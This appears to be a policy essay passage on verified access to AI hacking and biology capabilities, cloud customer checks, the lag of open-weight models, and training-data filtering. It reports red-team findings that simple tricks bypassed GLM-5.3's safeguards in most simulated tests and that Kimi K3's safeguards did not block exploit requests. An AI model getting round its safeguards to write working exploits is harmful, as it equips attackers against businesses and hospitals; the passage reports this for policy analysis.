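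Strict account security serves the same purpose, because a thief who takes over a verified account gets its privileges. Anthropic requires Red Team applicants to use company-controlled devices and run background checks on staff. It is also phasing out long-lived access keys, the codes that let a program use the model. These rules are a little like the vaults and steel cabinets the DEA requires distributors to have.

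Comparing a request with what a verified user should need is harder. A bank's red team might need one exploit this month and forty the next, so the number requested is a poor sign of misuse. The target is more informative. A request for an exploit against software the bank runs fits the team's stated purpose, but a request to attack a hospital's patient records does not. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An AI company could also ask for a list of approved targets and flag requests that name any others. Attackers could still disguise the target, and many flaws affect software that both the bank and the hospital use.

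Verified access for biology is less developed, or at least less public. Anthropic leaves its biology safeguards on in every tier of its security program. When the company released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it told biological research customers they could ask their account teams for an exemption from its filters. OpenAI announced a special access program for vetted life scientists the same year. Neither company appears to have published requirements for biologists as detailed as those for security testers.

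### Checks on cloud customers

Many businesses use AI models through cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models. Anthropic verifies these customers itself. For example, a business that uses Claude through Google Cloud has to link its Google project to an Anthropic account before it can apply. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet let people review automated safety flags, so Anthropic limits the program there to organizations exempt from its data-retention rule.

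Governments have considered making cloud companies check their customers too. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. Also in 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who bought enough computing power to train the most expensive models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

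These proposals would catch someone building a powerful model, but not someone who asks a finished model for help with an attack. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a threshold based on training would miss nearly all ordinary misuse.

### Who benefits from verification

Suppose 10,000 people a day ask an AI model to write a working exploit, and 10 of them are attackers. If the company refuses everyone, it stops all 10 attackers and turns away 9,990 honest people. If it instead helps only verified users, and 8,000 honest people and one attacker pass verification, it stops 9 attackers and turns away 1,990 honest people, about 80% fewer.

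Security professionals benefit most, since they are most likely to have the right documents. The remaining 1,990 may be worse off. The share of attackers among unverified users has risen from 0.1% to about 0.45%, so the company has a reason to treat unverified users more strictly, although more than 99% of them are honest.

Some of those people will be students. OpenAI's age limit excludes teenagers who are learning to find software flaws, and its individual tier requires a paid plan. Independent researchers can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not its Red Team Access, however skilled they are. The OSCP, one of the certificates Anthropic accepts from small testing firms, costs well over $1,000, which is much harder to afford in Kenya than in California.

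Approval can also depend on where an applicant lives. OpenAI says it can't approve people whose accounts are outside the regions where Daybreak is available. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel access. That concern is reasonable where a government might force a security firm to hand over its account, but the firm has no control over its government.

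Verification mistakes are hard to correct. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. The company also removed some Blue users after discovering a fault in its own verification process, then told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

Verification also ends anonymous use. A journalist who wants help analyzing spyware that a government put on her phone would have to give the AI company her passport, and the company would normally keep a record of what she asked. Identity documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a supplier may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, collected for age checks.

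These drawbacks are a good argument for requiring verification only for a few sensitive abilities. If the company in the example also serves 10 million people who never ask for an exploit, checking all of them would create a huge store of passports without stopping many more exploit writers. Both companies already let unverified users review their own code and fix known flaws. OpenAI states in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

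An ability is a good candidate for verification if it could do serious harm and most of its honest users can prove why they need it. Writing exploits for power-grid software fits well, because the people who test power grids have employers and contracts. Explaining how computer viruses work is a poor candidate, because far too many people are curious about it. Institutions can help with cases in between. Anthropic accepts applications from universities, so a university could vouch for a security class so that students don't have to apply separately.

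### Open-weight models

Someone who fails these checks can still download an open-weight model, and its maker can't suspend the user or take back the files. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines several tests. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

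The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. In October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Moonshot had not released the files for K3.1 Pro by then, so the gap may have narrowed since.

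A model six months behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. British and American government testers ran an older Moonshot model, Kimi K3, through a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once inside their networks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model's safeguards did not block requests for exploits or attacks.

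Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same tricks failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but the result fits what the government testers found with Kimi K3.

Cloud companies may have some influence over the use of large open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about ten 140-gigabyte data-center chips. Few people own such a machine, so most users would have to rent one or use somebody else's copy of the model. The rental company would know who was paying, but not necessarily what they were asking the model, and an order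 for ten chips would be unremarkable. Smaller open-weight models can run on a laptop without any company's involvement.

#### Removing dangerous training material

The maker of an open-weight model has to make it safer before releasing it. Moonshot tried to do this with K3.1 Pro by removing security-related material from two stages of training while keeping ordinary programming tasks. The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that could run any program on the target (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

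Moonshot also trained a version without the removal, which makes it possible to measure the effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

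The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and a model that solves four tasks in five is still very useful to an attacker. Hacking ability is hard to remove because it depends so heavily on general programming skill. Much of an attacker's work is finding flaws, which a model must also do to fix them.

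Removal may work better for biology, where more of the danger lies in specialized facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for small models. The filtering did not harm the models' other abilities, and they still lacked the dangerous knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example from a web search.

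Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those closed models have filters, bans and identity checks, so an attacker whom Anthropic refuses may get more practical help from a weaker model that answers him.

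Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for instance by letting more organizations check software that nobody has examined for years. Open models also have many uses outside security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without needing an internet connection or anyone's permission. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it.

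#### The comparison with street drugs

The closed system for medicines has never covered the whole drug supply either. Heroin and illegally made fentanyl reach users without passing through a registered distributor. Distributors should still watch pharmacies, because diverted pills also did enormous harm.

But open-weight models are a much better substitute than street drugs. People who buy heroin break the law, have to find a dealer, and risk dying from a dose of unknown strength, while people who download Kimi usually break no law and get the same files as everyone else. Seizing a shipment of fentanyl also leaves dealers with less to sell, but deleting one copy of a model doesn't affect the other copies.

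The supplies of heroin and open models also respond differently to enforcement. When legal pills became harder to get, illegal sellers gained customers and had a reason to bring in more heroin. Moonshot and Amazon release models mainly for ordinary users, so stricter checks at Anthropic would probably have little effect on how many open models exist, though they would affect how many attackers use them.

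Monitoring closed models is therefore most useful for abilities that open models don't yet have. A six-month lead is valuable in computer security if defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues report that the organizations in Anthropic's restricted program found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had comparable models. The software's owners still had to repair the flaws and persuade customers to install the repairs. The same lead would help less in biology, because developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people usually takes much longer than updating a program.
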